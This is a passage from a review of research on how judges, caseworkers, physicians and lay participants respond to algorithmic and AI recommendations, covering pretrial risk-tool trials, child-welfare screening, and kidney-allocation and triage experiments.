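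Staff could also influence the result without overriding it. The software offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not among them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some counsellors ticked the nearest option, such as "too much competition". Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile, whatever the automatic score. The override rate of 0.58% therefore understates how much the counsellors' own judgements affected people's profiles.

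### Doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice

Doctors may worry about a malpractice claim, in which a court asks whether they acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. If courts think better of doctors who follow an AI, its advice offers legal protection as well as information. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a vignette experiment in the United States, where lay juries usually decide such cases, and Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

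Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system before choosing a dose of chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

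Arranging the average ratings by the dose the patient received shows what the AI's support was worth:

| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, but its other statistics fit 6.07.)

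Among Americans, a doctor scored 0.42 points higher when the AI supported the dose given, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. Among German physicians, the AI's support clearly helped a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose, by 0.76 points, but the smaller gap for the standard dose could be due to chance. Among the German public, the support clearly helped only a doctor who gave the standard dose.

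These differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and every average was above the midpoint. Tacconelli and colleagues measured ratings of one imaginary case, not verdicts, and excluded nearly half of the American participants under rules they had set in advance. They also asked how other people would judge the doctor, so the ratings do not show how much doctors themselves fear blame or change their treatment because of it.

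Rejecting the AI's advice to give standard care lowered the doctor's rating in all three groups. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings. If real courts see such cases the same way, a doctor who distrusts an unusual recommendation could refuse it with little legal risk, while a doctor who wants to depart from standard care would be safer if the AI recommended doing so.

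## What judges and caseworkers do when they disagree with the tool

Many judges and caseworkers often go against the tool's advice, even though fear of blame gives them a reason to follow it. An override might come from information that wasn't available to the tool, from different values or from a mistake, and court records seldom show which. Researchers have learned most from trials that randomized whether a judge saw the tool's output, and from comparisons between judges who heard similar cases.

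### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk tool in a working criminal court, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return to court.

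Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Their counts give the following rates of cash bail:

| The tool recommended | Cash bail, judge had no printout | Cash bail, judge had the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

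When the judge had the tool's printout, the judge went against its recommendation in 24.5% of cases. In 162 of these 232 overrides, the judge chose a signature bond although the tool recommended cash bail. Accounts of the trial often give an override rate of about 30%, but that is how often the judge's decision differed from the recommendation when the judge could not see it. Agreement was therefore 5.6 percentage points higher with the printout, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

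Cash bail rose under one of the tool's recommendations and fell under the other, and the overall rate barely moved. If the scores had simply made the judge more worried about misconduct, cash bail should have risen under both. Green and Chen saw much the same pattern in their bail experiment. It could come from better estimates of risk, from compliance with the tool, or from the judge giving more weight to risk and less to the seriousness of the charge.

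In the early data, the printout may also have affected women's and men's cases differently. The judge set cash bail in 16% of women's cases with the printout and 21% without it, compared with 28% and 26% of men's cases. Imai and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because the trial included just 400 women. The PSA does not use sex, so any real difference came from how the judge used the scores as well as from the scores themselves.

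### Why the number of mistakes did not change

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the tool. They counted it as a mistake to give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or to require cash from someone who would have behaved without it. They couldn't observe the second kind of mistake directly, because nobody knows how defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

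Randomisation solves this problem because it made the two groups of defendants alike, so about the same share of each would have behaved on a signature bond. The records show which of these people got a signature bond and behaved. The rest got cash bail needlessly, and the records don't identify them. If the share who got a signature bond and behaved is larger in one group, the share who got cash bail needlessly must be smaller by about the same amount.

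In the early counts for new arrests, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and stayed free of arrest without the printout, compared with 53.1% with it. Needless cash bail must therefore have fallen by 0.7 percentage points. The share who got a signature bond and were then arrested fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The two kinds of mistake together fell by less than two points, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant change in mistakes about new arrests, violent arrests or missed court dates.

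Adding up the two kinds of mistake assumes that they are equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied this assumption when comparing the unaided judge with a hypothetical system that always followed the tool's recommendation. For missed court dates, the judge did better if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. For violent arrests, the threshold was 0.35. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool alone was clearly better.

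*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial, in which the tool had more effect on decisions about some high-risk defendants. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new arrest, 58% got a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. Most of the others got cash bail of $500 or less. But 27% of all defendants had a new arrest without the printout and 28% with it. The printout did not significantly change missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

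Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA seems to have ranked defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. They also estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the kind of bail they got.

If that estimate is right, a change in the judge's values could not have shown up in the crime figures. Suppose the judge came to care much less about liberty and moved 100 of every 1,000 defendants from signature bonds to cash bail. If this kept 5% of those 100 from being arrested, there would be five fewer arrests per 1,000 defendants, a fall of half a percentage point, and the trial would still have found no effect on crime.

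### How one commissioner read the scores

One court commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases in the trial, which is why reports of it refer to "the judge" (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). Another commissioner, Brian Asmus, also decided bail, and a photograph in the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* shows him doing so in May 2018. The defendant had three pending cases, one of them over an alleged attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The tool recommended a signature bond. Asmus called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" (Associated Press, 2019). When a judge finds a case this close, a recommendation can settle it without changing what the judge values.

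Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the printout's score for missing court and the missed dates behind it, then at whether the defendant had a pending case, then at the score for new arrests. He mostly ignored the violence flag because he thought it was too crude. The flag also mattered less to his main question, since Wisconsin law allows bail only as high as is needed to bring the defendant back to court.

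Hanson gave less attention to the recommendation too. He doubted that it was based on evidence and suspected that it came from a hurried local debate about community standards. For example, he said the system's definition of violent crime included shoving but not firing a gun into a building. He accepted the tool's predictions but reserved judgement on the values the county had added to them. Some of his overrides may therefore reflect a disagreement he already had with the county.

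His account also suggests that the trial understated the tool's influence. As he became familiar with the PSA, he thought he got better at guessing the scores when he had no printout. If those guesses affected his decisions, the two groups of cases differed less than the researchers intended.

However, some of the measured effect may have been compliance. Hanson often asked lawyers why they wanted something other than what the printout recommended. If he forgot to mention the printout when announcing a decision, a staff member in the courtroom would mention it, so he could not ignore it privately.

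Greiner and colleagues also found that bail varied less in type and amount when the commissioner had the printout. The scores may have made his estimates more consistent from case to case, which could also explain Green and Chen's bail results without any change in values. He may instead have been following a fixed table more often.

Hanson called the tool "the best tool I have" and said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

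### Utah, and where a decision makes a difference

*Triage Score* describes a larger trial of 9,855 cases that some of the same researchers ran in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from a file, with no hearing and no lawyers. The file held the charges, the police officer's account of the arrest and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA.

Utah's judges were far stricter than the PSA. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they did not see its recommendation and 23.6% when they did. Nearly all of this increase came from cases where the PSA recommended release. In those cases, judges released about 20% of defendants when they could not see the recommendation and 28% when they could. When the PSA recommended against release, the share rose only from about 15% to 16%.

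Judges in Utah went against the PSA's recommendation in 52% of the cases where they could see it, about twice the rate in Dane County. They had disagreed with it in 58% of the cases where they couldn't see it, so the PSA increased agreement by about six points, almost the same as in Dane County. The override rate mostly reflects how far the judges' existing practice was from the tool's advice, and a high rate is not evidence that the tool changed their values.

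It is less clear why only the recommendations to release had an effect. The judges may have learned that many defendants were less dangerous than they had assumed. They may also have felt less exposed to criticism with a document to support a lenient decision, as judges in Kentucky perhaps did. The Utah judges decided without a public hearing, but their decisions still went on record under their names.

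*Triage Score* also raises Starr's objection to sentencing tools, that a score predicts who will offend but not how much the court's decision would change that risk. The simple threshold model hides this problem because it assumes that detention prevents all misconduct. Cash bail does not prevent all misconduct, since many people pay it and are released.

Suppose a man has a 40% chance of a new arrest whether or not he has to pay bail. A woman has a 20% chance if she is released without paying and a 5% chance if she has to pay. A risk score ranks the man as more dangerous, but cash bail would lower only the woman's risk, by 15 percentage points. If a new arrest does 10 units of harm and cash bail does 1, bail is justified only when it cuts the risk by more than 1/10, or 10 percentage points, so the judge should require it from her but not from him.

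The paper sorts defendants into four groups on this basis. "Safe" defendants would stay out of trouble whether or not they had to pay bail, and "hopeless" ones would offend either way. "Preventable" defendants would offend only if released without bail. The "backlash" group would offend only if they had to pay, perhaps because the payment strains their finances. A triage score would estimate a defendant's chance of being in each group. The paper sets out the mathematics for using such scores but doesn't build one.

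Someone would still have to decide how bad each result is, including whether needless bail is worse than the direct harm it does because the judge could have avoided it. When the researchers varied these values, their conclusion about the existing PSA changed. The more harm they attributed to cash bail, the more often they preferred decisions made with the PSA, since judges who saw it used less cash bail.

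### Which judges' overrides beat the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to tell whether judges overrode a risk tool because they estimated risk differently or because they applied a different threshold. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had used the tool for many years.

They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If the tool recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70, they compare the judge's 70 with the 70 defendants the algorithm rates safest. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking but wants to take less risk would release those same 70 and see the same amount of misconduct. If the people the judge actually released misbehave more often, strictness cannot explain it, and the judge must have ranked some defendants less accurately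 than the algorithm did.

The researchers also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They relied on the roughly random assignment of cases to judges, which meant that lenient judges released the kinds of people whom strict ones detained.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges overrode it about as often as the rest and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from information the algorithm did not have. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

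In a survey, the more accurate judges put much more importance on mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the less accurate judges put far more on demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. The survey comes close to measuring how much weight judges give to different values, but they took it long after the tool was introduced, so there are no answers from before the tool to compare with theirs.

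The less accurate judges also became much more likely to detain people with low risk scores after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The earlier case contained almost no information about the later defendants. Either it temporarily raised these judges' estimates of risk or it made them mind a bad outcome more. A risk score is therefore only one of the things that draw a judge's attention to danger, and some of the others are much more vivid.

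These results assume that judges should consider only the risk of misconduct, as the law in that city requires. Angelova and colleagues therefore treat any other aim as a source of error. A judge who detained people because their alleged crimes were especially cruel would look like a bad forecaster, even if the judge's forecasts were perfect. The researchers got similar results when they counted only violent offences, when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and when they looked separately at more and less serious charges. Other moral aims are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, though they could explain some individual overrides.

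### When moral views decide whether a score counts

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges used it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise their results. A defendant's age, marital status and job predicted more lenient departures from the tool's advice. Race also predicted departures, with longer sentences for Black defendants. In a simulation, always following the advice led to shorter sentences, fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending.

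The tool's influence on sentences also fell over time. If seeing the scores had gradually made judges care more about risk, that influence should have grown. Judges may have lost confidence in the tool or gone back to old habits. When they departed from it, they seem to have been making ordinary moral judgements about sentencing, in which a steady job or a family might count in someone's favour whatever the predicted risk. But they may have believed that people with jobs and families were less likely to reoffend than the tool predicted.

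The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges about pretrial scores and found that they used their own moral views of the charges to decide when a score was legitimate. For example, a judge who thinks a drug charge trivial might cite a low score as a reason for release, then dismiss an equally low score for a charge they find abhorrent. The moral judgement comes first and determines how much influence the score has. Interviews can't measure how often this happens, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately, but this pattern would help explain why average effects are small, because a score that matters for only some charges will seem weak when researchers pool all the cases.

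Differences between judges could hide effects in the same way. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, but did not test a risk tool. After they set aside cases that no simple rule could explain, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and past warrants could predict at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. But each magistrate had a different rule. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result as in their own earlier cases 76% of the time, and the same result as a colleague only about 55% of the time.

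If a tool made one judge stricter and another more lenient, their average strictness might not change. Researchers could model how each judge weighed the factors in a case before and after the tool arrived, but they would still need to find out why any weights changed. A judge who starts treating young defendants more harshly may have learned that they miss court more often, or may have stopped seeing youth as an excuse.

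### Child-abuse reports in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fault to test whether workers would follow the wrong scores. Workers did change their decisions after the tool arrived, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records to compare with the score, and evidently kept using them. This is good evidence against automation bias in that office,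 at least for errors large enough to look odd.

Workers also reduced a racial gap in which reports were investigated. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers described looking at the whole situation and correcting for the tool's limits. Some of these corrections reflect a disagreement about facts, since a family that has used many public services has a longer record and may look riskier than it is. Workers may also have cared about fairness for its own sake, but it is impossible to tell how much from the decisions alone.

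Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that workers also override the tool because it predicts removal from home over two years, while they are mainly concerned with whether a child is safe now. Suppose a caller reports that a child with a long family history of agency involvement came to school in dirty clothes. The score may be high and accurate, but the report may contain nothing that calls for an urgent visit. A worker who closes the case can fully accept the prediction and share the designers' concern for children, so the override does not show that the worker rejects the score or has different values.

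### How modest the effects are

Most of these results fit Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that risk tools have had at most modest effects. They acknowledge that their review is not systematic, so it may have missed relevant studies. They rely heavily on the Dane County trial, arguing that its null result implies the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. Interim data from one county, where one commissioner heard most of the cases, are limited support for such a broad claim. They also report that the judge followed the tool 70% of the time when it was available, although the trial's counts give 75.5%.

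The other evidence they cite is consistent with larger effects. A meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies found that tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. The review calls this a small reduction, but it would lower the share of defendants jailed by a court from 50% to 39%. The better reason for doubt is that more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

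Effects also depend on how much authority the advice carries. In Dane County and Utah, judges could ignore the recommendation with few consequences, and agreement with it rose by about six percentage points. In Kentucky, where the recommendation came from a statute, release without money bail rose by 15 points among the defendants it covered.

The same applies to the review's finding that judges show no sign of relying too much on these tools. Judges have secure positions and a professional duty to decide for themselves, and Allegheny's hotline workers had other information to check the score against. ICE officers lack that independence, and they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

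## Experiments with AI feedback in kidney allocation and triage

Experiments on kidney allocation can come closer to people's values than court records do, because researchers can state the relevant facts about each patient.

### Random feedback about a person's own values

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, ran three experiments on AI feedback with members of the American public. Participants read a statement about what they themselves cared about, rather than advice about the patients. The statement appeared to come from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it at random. People's idea of who they are can affect what they do, so someone who reads that they care about life expectancy might start to choose on that basis.

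In each choice, participants decided which of two 40-year-olds would get a kidney. One would live longer with it, and the other had more dependent children. The researchers told participants that either transplant would probably work and that the patient who missed out would probably live less than a year. They recorded how often each participant chose the patient with the longer life expectancy.

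In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices between two patients before they saw any feedback. One patient always had a life expectancy of 20 years and no dependents. The other had four dependents and a life expectancy of between 1 and 19 years. Participants then read that they cared "a lot" about either life expectancy or dependents, and made the same ten choices again in a new order. Their answers barely changed, with no sign of a shift towards the feedback.

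In the second experiment, 322 people got the feedback before making any choices. To make it believable, the researchers first asked them to rate 14 statements about what should matter, none of which mentioned life expectancy or dependents. Most participants then read that they cared more about one of these than the other, while a control group got no feedback. Everyone then made 20 choices. The third experiment, with 369 people, was similar, except that some participants read that the assessment came from a test by "expert psychologists".

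| Feedback | Apparent source | Chose longer life, second experiment | Chose longer life, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 40% |
| Cares more about life expectancy | AI | 56% | 45% |
| Cares more about life expectancy | psychologists | – | 60% |
| Cares more about dependents | AI | 40% | 42% |
| Cares more about dependents | psychologists | – | 42% |

The rise from 45% to 56% is about two extra choices out of 20. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the feedback had no effect, was 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. That figure counts only movement in the predicted direction, and a test for movement in either direction would give about 0.11. Another group, who got the same feedback and also had to say whether they agreed with it, chose the longer life 56% of the time too, with a p-value of 0.057. But the researchers compared both groups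 with the same control group of 65 people, so if that group happened to score low, both results would look like effects of the feedback.

In the third experiment, the AI's feedback about life expectancy had no significant effect (p = 0.15). The figure in that group was 45%, the same as in the second experiment's control group, which received no feedback. When the same statement was attributed to psychologists, the figure rose to 60% (p < 0.001), and the difference between the two sources was also statistically significant (p = 0.01). Feedback about dependents had no detectable effect in any of the experiments, whatever its source.

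The evidence that AI feedback changed people's choices is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports "some evidence" of an influence, and the paper's closing discussion refers to an effect in the expected direction in all three experiments, although the first found none. A poster by McElfresh, Conitzer and colleagues, from the same team, drops the qualification and gives as its main finding that fake AI feedback "can influence people's moral judgments". The paper also reports standard deviations of 10 to 13 points, which make the gaps look more reliable than they are. Its figures for smaller subgroups imply a standard deviation of about 36 points, which fits the borderline p-values. A small effect is still possible, since the AI's feedback about life expectancy moved the average in the expected direction in both later experiments.

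The result for psychologists is much firmer, but it may not reflect a change in values. Chan and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought a psychologist's assessment was better evidence of their preferences, or may have responded to the word "expert", which the AI's label lacked. The researchers also told this group that their choices would help psychologists develop a test, so some people may have complied by trying to answer as the test predicted. The experiment did not include a later set of choices without feedback, which could have helped distinguish compliance from a change in values.

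### Whether people with a rule are harder to influence

Chan and colleagues think the first experiment may have failed because the initial ten choices gave people time to settle on a rule. A participant might have decided, for example, to choose the parent of four unless the other patient would live at least ten years longer. A later comment on what they cared about would give them little reason to choose differently, whereas someone without a rule might use the comment to form one.

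If this is right, a transplant doctor who has made hundreds of such decisions may ignore feedback that would sway a trainee. Timing would also matter for experienced people facing an unfamiliar problem, as many doctors did when they had to ration ventilators. Feedback could influence them more if it arrived before they had thought about the problem than if it arrived an hour later.

However, the experiments differed in more than timing. The later feedback compared the two considerations directly, and the later choices varied both of them, which made it harder to apply a simple rule. In the first experiment, only 32 people received the feedback about life expectancy, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. Some participants may also have recognised the ten choices and repeated their answers. Finally, a rule that someone makes up in a few minutes online is a poor proxy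 for a professional's settled view.

Many participants in the second experiment may have had a view before they made any choices. Among those who read that they cared more about dependents and had to say whether they agreed, 46 of 67 agreed, even though the statement was random. Those who agreed then chose the longer life 34% of the time, compared with 81% for those who disagreed. Prior views could explain this difference without any rebellion against the feedback, because anyone who already favoured life expectancy would naturally reject the statement and then choose the longer life. Chan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these subgroups.

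### Predictions about the patients

AI systems in hospitals are more likely to make predictions about patients than to comment on a doctor's values. *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested how a prediction affects choices between kidney patients. The patients differed in how long they had waited, how severe their disease was and whether they had once donated a kidney. Some participants also saw each patient's predicted chance of surviving five years after a transplant.

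The predictions changed people's choices even when both patients had the same predicted chance. This looks like a change in how people weighed their values, because equal predictions give no direct reason to prefer either patient. But it could also reflect a change in their beliefs about the facts. For example, someone who wants the kidney to do the most good might pass over the sicker patient because they expect the transplant to fail. If they then learn that both patients have a 90% chance of survival, they might choose the sicker patient with the same goal in mind.

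In another experiment, participants relied more on a prediction from an AI than on one from a doctor, and most of this difference came from people under 40. They also gave less weight to the other facts when the prediction came from an AI. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people may treat an AI's prediction as a summary of everything else in the file. If so, a waiting time that has nothing to do with survival could lose influence because people assume the AI has already taken it into account. Fairness would then count for less in the decision without anyone having decided that it should.

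The AI label therefore had different effects in the two sets of experiments. People seem to have trusted an AI more than a doctor to predict survival, but trusted an AI less than psychologists to describe their values.

### Recommendations from an AI with similar values

*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment in which an AI recommended which patient should get the kidney. Participants were randomly assigned to receive no recommendations, recommendations from an AI with values like their own, or recommendations from an AI with different values. The AI with different values had the larger overall effect on decisions. But when participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to change their decision if its values were similar to theirs.

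These results are compatible because a similar AI disagrees with people less often, so it can change fewer decisions even if it is more persuasive each time it disagrees. For example, if a dissimilar AI disagrees with someone in 60 of 100 cases and changes their mind in a fifth of those, it changes 12 decisions. A similar AI might disagree in only 20 cases and change their mind in two-fifths of them, which makes 8.

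A count of switches also combines the two kinds of change, which may mean different things. A person who switches to a similar AI's choice may be correcting a slip, since Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers to the same kidney case vary even without advice. That switch could bring the decision closer to the person's usual values. Someone who switches to a dissimilar AI's choice is more likely to be moving away from those values.

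Participants did not have to believe that the AI shared their values for this to happen. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the effect to the values displayed in the recommendations. Systems built to match one medic's priorities, like those in DARPA's In the Moment programme, could therefore be more persuasive even if nobody told the medic about the match. The experiment provides better evidence about decisions than about values, because the researchers made only a preliminary analysis of whether participants' ethical preferences had shifted as a group.

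### Human and AI advisers in a rescue simulation

People may follow an AI's moral advice even if they don't regard the AI as a moral authority. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, asked 428 members of the public to operate drones in a computer simulation. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, knowing that the wreckage could kill people on the ground.

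Operators had 30 seconds to choose one of three locations. In the gas-mask version, for example, the options could be an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 or a 48% chance of saving 92. The first is the most likely to succeed but would save about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the others. Choosing between a safer rescue and a larger expected number of survivors is partly a moral question. Each operator made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. For some operators, the expert only gave advice, while for others it made a choice that they could veto.

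Participants trusted the AI's abilities more than the human expert's (average ratings of 5.66 and 5.15) but gave the AI a lower rating for moral trust (4.46 compared with 5.00). On average, about 121 participants said that a moral term on the questionnaire, such as "sincere", did not apply to the AI, compared with about 45 for the human expert.

Participants' lower moral trust in the AI did not make them less likely to accept its choices. In the first two decisions, they rejected about half of the suggestions from either expert. In the last two, they rejected 39% and 38% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 46% and 43% of the human's. These differences should be read with some caution, because they are small and the p-value reported for the second decision does not match the percentages. Whether the expert advised or decided made no clear difference.

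The time limit may explain why participants relied on an adviser they did not consider moral. Working out three expected values in 30 seconds is hard, so they may have left the arithmetic to the AI. If so, they accepted its answer to a moral question, whether to prefer a safer rescue or a larger one, because they trusted its arithmetic. But Tolmeijer and colleagues did not include a group that decided without an expert's advice, so we don't know how many participants would have made the same choices anyway.

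They also asked who was morally responsible for the harm, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated the human expert 4.39, the AI 2.64, the AI's programmer 3.69 and its seller 3.81. They held themselves equally responsible whether they worked with the human expert or the AI. On this evidence, shifting more of the blame to the AI does not explain why participants followed it.

Other research has found the same gap between what people think of an AI adviser and how they respond to its advice. Shryock reports in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision making, study finds* that research led by the University of Kent found people preferred human moral advisers even when an AI gave identical advice. Dickerson and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated language models' moral advice as more balanced or empathetic than human advice but were still reluctant to give machines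 moral authority. Asking people whether they want moral advice from an AI is therefore a poor way to predict whether the advice would influence them.

### Health professionals in a simulated pandemic

The clearest description of deference comes from a small study of triage in the Netherlands. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked seven health professionals to send simulated patients home, to a general ward or to intensive care. Beds were limited, and patients got worse while they waited. Participants treated one group of 16 patients alone, then worked with three versions of a computer assistant, each with more control than the last.

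The first version only gave advice. When the advice matched the professionals' decisions, they took this as confirmation. When it didn't, many took it as a sign to change their decision, because they thought it represented what doctors in general would do. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, the advice came from ten people without medical expertise, who had chosen care for each patient with no limit on beds and so had never considered who should get the last one.

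The assistant also gave explanations, which might have prompted some doubts, but participants said they had no time to read them. One ignored them because the advice seemed to come from other doctors. Afterwards, all seven said their decisions had been consistent with their own moral values. They may have changed their minds, or seen the advice as settling a medical question. The researchers relied on interviews and did not report how many decisions changed, so the study shows how deference can happen but not how common it is.

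The other two versions used participants' own priorities, as stated in a questionnaire on whether to favour patients by age, profession, gender or family situation. The system gave each patient 1 to 3 points for the severity of their symptoms, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each priority. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care. The four priorities together could therefore outweigh a difference in severity. If a participant favoured people under 60, health workers, women and parents, a moderately ill 40-year-old mother who worked as a nurse would score 2 + 1 = 3 and qualify. A severely ill 70-year-old man with no children and no medical job would score 3 − 1 = 2 and go to the ward.

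In one version, the system passed the difficult moral choices to the human and handled the other patients. In the last version, it made every decision and participants could only watch. No participant felt that filling in the questionnaire had given them control, and they felt least responsible for patients when they could not intervene. One participant understood the system's reasoning but did not always agree with its decisions, even though it was applying their own priorities. People can sincerely endorse a general priority and still reject what it implies for a particular patient, so disagreeing with a system like this doesn't necessarily mean that someone's values have changed since they answered the questionnaire.

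van der Waa and colleagues gave everyone the versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected how participants compared them. Five of the seven ranked the advice-only version first, mainly because they felt in complete control of the decisions. Yet this was the version in which many of them changed their own decisions to match the advice.

### Medical advice with a factual standard

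Larger trials with doctors have mostly tested whether advice improves medical decisions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor describing symptoms of a possible heart problem. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after getting advice from the language model GPT-4. Accuracy, measured against medical guidelines, rose from 47% to 65% for the white patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black patient.

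On the triage question, only 12% of physicians initially chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most wanted a stress test within two or three days. Some were reassured because the symptoms had passed. Physicians who changed their answer may have raised their estimate of the patient's risk without changing their view of how much risk justifies an emergency visit.

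The guidelines also contain a value judgement, since someone had to decide how many unnecessary emergency visits are worth one timely treatment. If a physician followed the advice without changing their estimate of the risk, they would have either complied with that judgement or adopted it. Either would appear as the same improvement in the trial's accuracy scores. Some of the improvement may also have come from taking a second look, because Goh and colleagues gave advice to every physician and randomised only which patient they saw. By May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended the stress test instead, so the advice was not stable.

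The decisions in the intensive-care trial at Imperial College London had no agreed correct answer, but they were still about the effects of treatment. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse, for *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses and could change their own. The researchers had invented the recommendations and set two of the six at levels that specialists judged dangerously high or low.

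Physicians changed a dose in 46% of the 228 cases. They said they would stop the AI from giving its recommended treatment in 83% of the unsafe cases and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% in the paper's abstract also includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. When the nurse argued for the unsafe treatment, only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

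Physicians could reject an unsafe recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations. In absolute terms, the dose of the blood-pressure drug moved by an average of 0.08 units after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

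The physicians were trying to help one patient and had no competing claims to settle, so their changes were not moral shifts. Someone who raises a dose after seeing the AI's figure has usually changed their view of what will keep the patient alive. In the kidney experiments, participants already knew how long each patient would live and how many dependent children they had, so those who changed their choice had no such medical fact to revise.

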